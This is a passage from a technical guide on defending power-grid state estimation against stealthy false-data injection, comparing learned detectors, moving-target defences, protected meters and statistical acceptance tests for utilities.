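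The three-meter example shows why small changes to the lines may not be enough. The injection (1, 1, 2) is stealthy when H is (1, 1, 2). If the utility changes H to (1, 1, 2.2), the old injection leaves a residual of only 0.11, below the threshold of 0.3. If H becomes (1, 1, 3), the residual is 0.43 and the test raises an alarm. But large changes move the grid further from its cheapest operating point.

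| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Evasive attacks caught | Computing time | Rise in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voting networks, six adversarially trained | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Residual test with large line changes | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Ten voting networks, one adversarially trained, with small line changes | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

Small line changes caught only 2% to 9% of attacks on three grids when used with just the residual test, so the combination is clearly better than that pairing. For a utility that spends $1 million a day on generation, the combination would cost about $1,000 a day and the large line changes about $16,000. These figures exclude the price of the devices, which the paper assumes are already in place.

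The comparison with fixed defences is uneven because the attackers had different knowledge. The attacker who completely defeated adversarial training knew the current network. The attacks on the ten voting networks were designed against the single network from which those ten were derived, and the attacks on the combined defence also relied on the old line settings. Nobody tested an attacker who had obtained the ten networks in service.

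*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested a different moving-target defence against an adaptive attacker. The defence shuffles the labels that identify each measurement on its way to the control centre, so a change meant for one reading lands on another and fails the residual test. A learned controller decides how many labels to shuffle and which ones. The simulated attacker could see how many labels the controller had last shuffled, but not which ones.

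With the paper's main controller, only 1.1% to 2.6% of the false values both reached their targets and escaped detection. But the estimate's error at the targeted readings was 38% on the 14-bus grid and 21% on the 118-bus grid, up from 15% and 5% with attackers who did not adapt. The attacker's training rewarded damage more than concealment, so an attacker trained mainly to hide might exceed 2.6%.

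Shuffling can be worse than no defence if the key is stolen. In one version, with a fifth of the labels shuffled and the key compromised, 46% of the false values stayed hidden, compared with 31% without shuffling. Haider and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting some labels instead of recovering them with the key, but they have not measured how well the combination works when the key is stolen. In a hardware test with 19 measuring units, the defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings (85%). It should do little against false values inserted before the shuffle, such as inside the meter.

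### Protected meters, query limits and fallbacks

Protected meters use authenticated channels or tamper-resistant equipment, so an attacker can change fewer readings. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter rules out exact stealthy injections. For any grid in the DC model, protection rules out such injections if the protected readings alone determine the state, because an injection Hc that leaves those readings unchanged must then have c = 0.

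On the 118-bus grid, which has 117 unknown angles, this takes at least 117 well-chosen meters. A utility would more likely protect the meters that matter for its critical lines, using the security index as a first guide. *Moving Target Defense* mentions high capital costs but gives no figures.

This defence, unlike most of those above, does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. It still allows injections that stay within the residual test's tolerance, and it fails if an intruder steals the keys or tampers with a sensor before its reading is authenticated.

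Query limits help only if more queries would have improved the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a search with up to 420 queries per attacked connection did almost no better against two tree-based detectors than one with up to 168. Query limits also do nothing against an attacker who has a stolen copy of the detector, or one who learns from its old outputs, as Ren and colleagues' attacker did. They are easy to add and worth having, but a utility should not accept a detector because of them.

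Utilities should keep conventional checks, such as the residual test and range limits, running alongside any learned detector, as the advice on fallbacks from CISA and its partners implies. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes a similar view held by Saman Zonouz, who leads a laboratory there on the security of physical systems. He wants the grid to keep operating safely when an attacker compromises an AI system or the system fails, since no AI system is immune to either. Conventional checks miss stealthy injections, so a utility that falls back on them may also need to keep more spare capacity on its critical lines.

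### Worst case or average

Suppose the utility can afford only one of two remedies and tests both against two attackers. Attacker A replays old readings. Attacker B has a copy of the detector and designs each injection to evade it.

| Remedy | A missed | B missed | Worst case | Average if A is nine times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| Protected meters | 25% | 20% | 25% | 24.5% |

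Protected meters have the better worst case, but retraining has the better average, at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14. Its average is better whenever A is more than twice as likely as B, so if the utility is confident that A is at least five times as likely, it doesn't need the exact ratio to choose.

Averaging miss rates treats all missed attacks as equally harmful. If the odds are nine to one that the attacker is A rather than B, and a missed attack by B does ten times as much damage as one by A, the expected damage is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 × 10 = 59 units with retraining and 42.5 with protected meters. At those odds, protected meters are the better choice if a missed attack by B does more than 4.5 times as much damage as one by A.

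The average is the right guide when attacks are frequent enough to estimate, attackers do not respond to the defence, and the utility can recover from each loss. Electricity theft comes closer to meeting these conditions than attacks on state estimation, although thieves adapt too. The worst case is the better guide when one successful attack could cause lasting damage or when attackers can choose their method after seeing the defence. An intruder who could use either method would switch to B's once the utility had chosen retraining, so the odds of nine to one would no longer apply.

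If the threat model includes an attacker who controls every meter and every key, both remedies could miss 100% of that attacker's attacks, and the worst-case rule would give no reason to prefer either. The threat model should therefore exclude attackers whom neither remedy can affect, and the utility has to deal with them in other ways. A reasonable compromise is to consider only remedies that miss at most, say, 30% of the attacks by each attacker in the threat model, and choose the one with the lowest average miss rate, which in this case is protected meters.

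### Alarm limits and acceptance thresholds

Every countermeasure that raises its own alarms uses some of the control room's capacity to investigate them. The utility in the earlier example can investigate two false alarms a day. At one decision a minute, the low-noise check would raise 58 a day at its published false-alarm rate of about 4%. If the check and the learned detector split the limit equally, each can raise one false alarm a day, a rate of 0.07%. Nobody has reported how many attacks the low-noise check catches at that rate.

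Waiting for repeated alarms can reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent from one minute to the next, requiring two in a row would cut them from 58 a day to about 2.3, and a check that catches 99% of attacked snapshots would still catch 98% of pairs. The one-minute delay hardly matters for an attack that has to last 30 minutes. Real false alarms cluster, though, so the utility has to measure the reduction on its own data.

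The utility should write down its acceptance thresholds and the sample size before the test. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for a given attack is below 5%, a detector has to catch all of 59 independent attacks, or miss at most one of 93. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% meets that requirement but has only about a 30% chance of catching all 59. A longer test that allows more misses at the same confidence level is fairer to the vendor, because a good detector is more likely to pass, while one that misses 5% or more of attacks still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

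The rules should also specify how many attempts the vendor gets. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-attack test by luck, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### Acting on the gap between attack and proof

With a limit on hidden megawatts, the result can fall into one of three ranges. Say the limit is 10 MW.

| Best attack found | Proved upper bound | Decision |
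|---|---|---|
| 14 MW | Any | Reject or repair |
| 8 MW | 9 MW | Accept |
| 8 MW | 13 MW | Undecided |

In the first case, a better proof cannot change the result, so the utility should spend the money on a remedy. In the undecided case, it should set a deadline and a budget for closing the gap. Either an attack that hides more than 10 MW or a proof that no attack can would decide the case. For tree-based detectors, an exact search may find such an attack or prove that none exists. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used an exact search to check whether its simpler searches had missed better attacks on its tree models, and the exact search confirmed their results.

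If the gap is still open at the deadline, the utility should plan for the upper bound. It could lower the line's limit in the dispatch program by 3 MW. The true flow can exceed that limit by at most the hidden 13 MW, so it would exceed the line's actual rating by at most 10 MW. Cheap generation behind the line would then produce slightly less. The cost of replacing that output would help the utility decide how much a tighter proof is worth.

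The same approach works for detection rates. In the sample report, the detection rate was 52% under the strongest attack found, and the proven minimum was 38%. A utility that requires 35% could accept the detector on this criterion, and one that requires 60% should reject it. A utility that requires 45% can't yet tell whether the detector meets its requirement, and should not assume that the true worst-case rate is the midpoint of the two figures.

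### Retesting with fresh attacks

The adaptive search that follows a repair has to account for the repair. If the utility has added a check for unusually low noise, for instance, the new attacks should have a normal amount of noise.

Even so, new versions of familiar attacks are not enough. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compared two tests of the same four detector types at a 1% false-alarm rate. One test altered attacks from families in the training data, and the other used a family left out of it.

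| Detector | Worst result on altered familiar attacks | Average on unfamiliar families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% or more | 76% |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% or more | 40% |
| Convolutional network | 91% | 26% |
| Transformer | At least 91% | 23% |

The data come from ordinary computer networks, so the figures do not apply to a grid, but a utility can use the same method. It can withhold one family of attacks, such as those from one type of attack generator, from whoever retrains the detector and use that family only in the acceptance test. Once the vendor has seen the results, that family no longer provides an independent test, so the next test needs a different one.

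The utility should decide in advance which events, besides retraining and new meters, trigger a new test. Examples are a leaked copy of the detector, a newly published attack that fits the threat model, a change in how measurements travel through the network, and a line that regularly runs closer to its limit than it did during the test. Running a line closer to its limit doesn't change the detection rate, but a missed attack that would have been harmless during the test can then cause an overload.

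Alarm counts can provide a numerical trigger. A detector that averages two false alarms a day should produce about 14 a week. If the alarms are independent, chance alone will produce more than 21 in about 3% of weeks and fewer than 7 in about 1%. A high count may mean drift or a real intrusion. A low count also deserves attention, because operators rarely complain about a quiet detector. It may be the result of poisoned training data or a stalled program.
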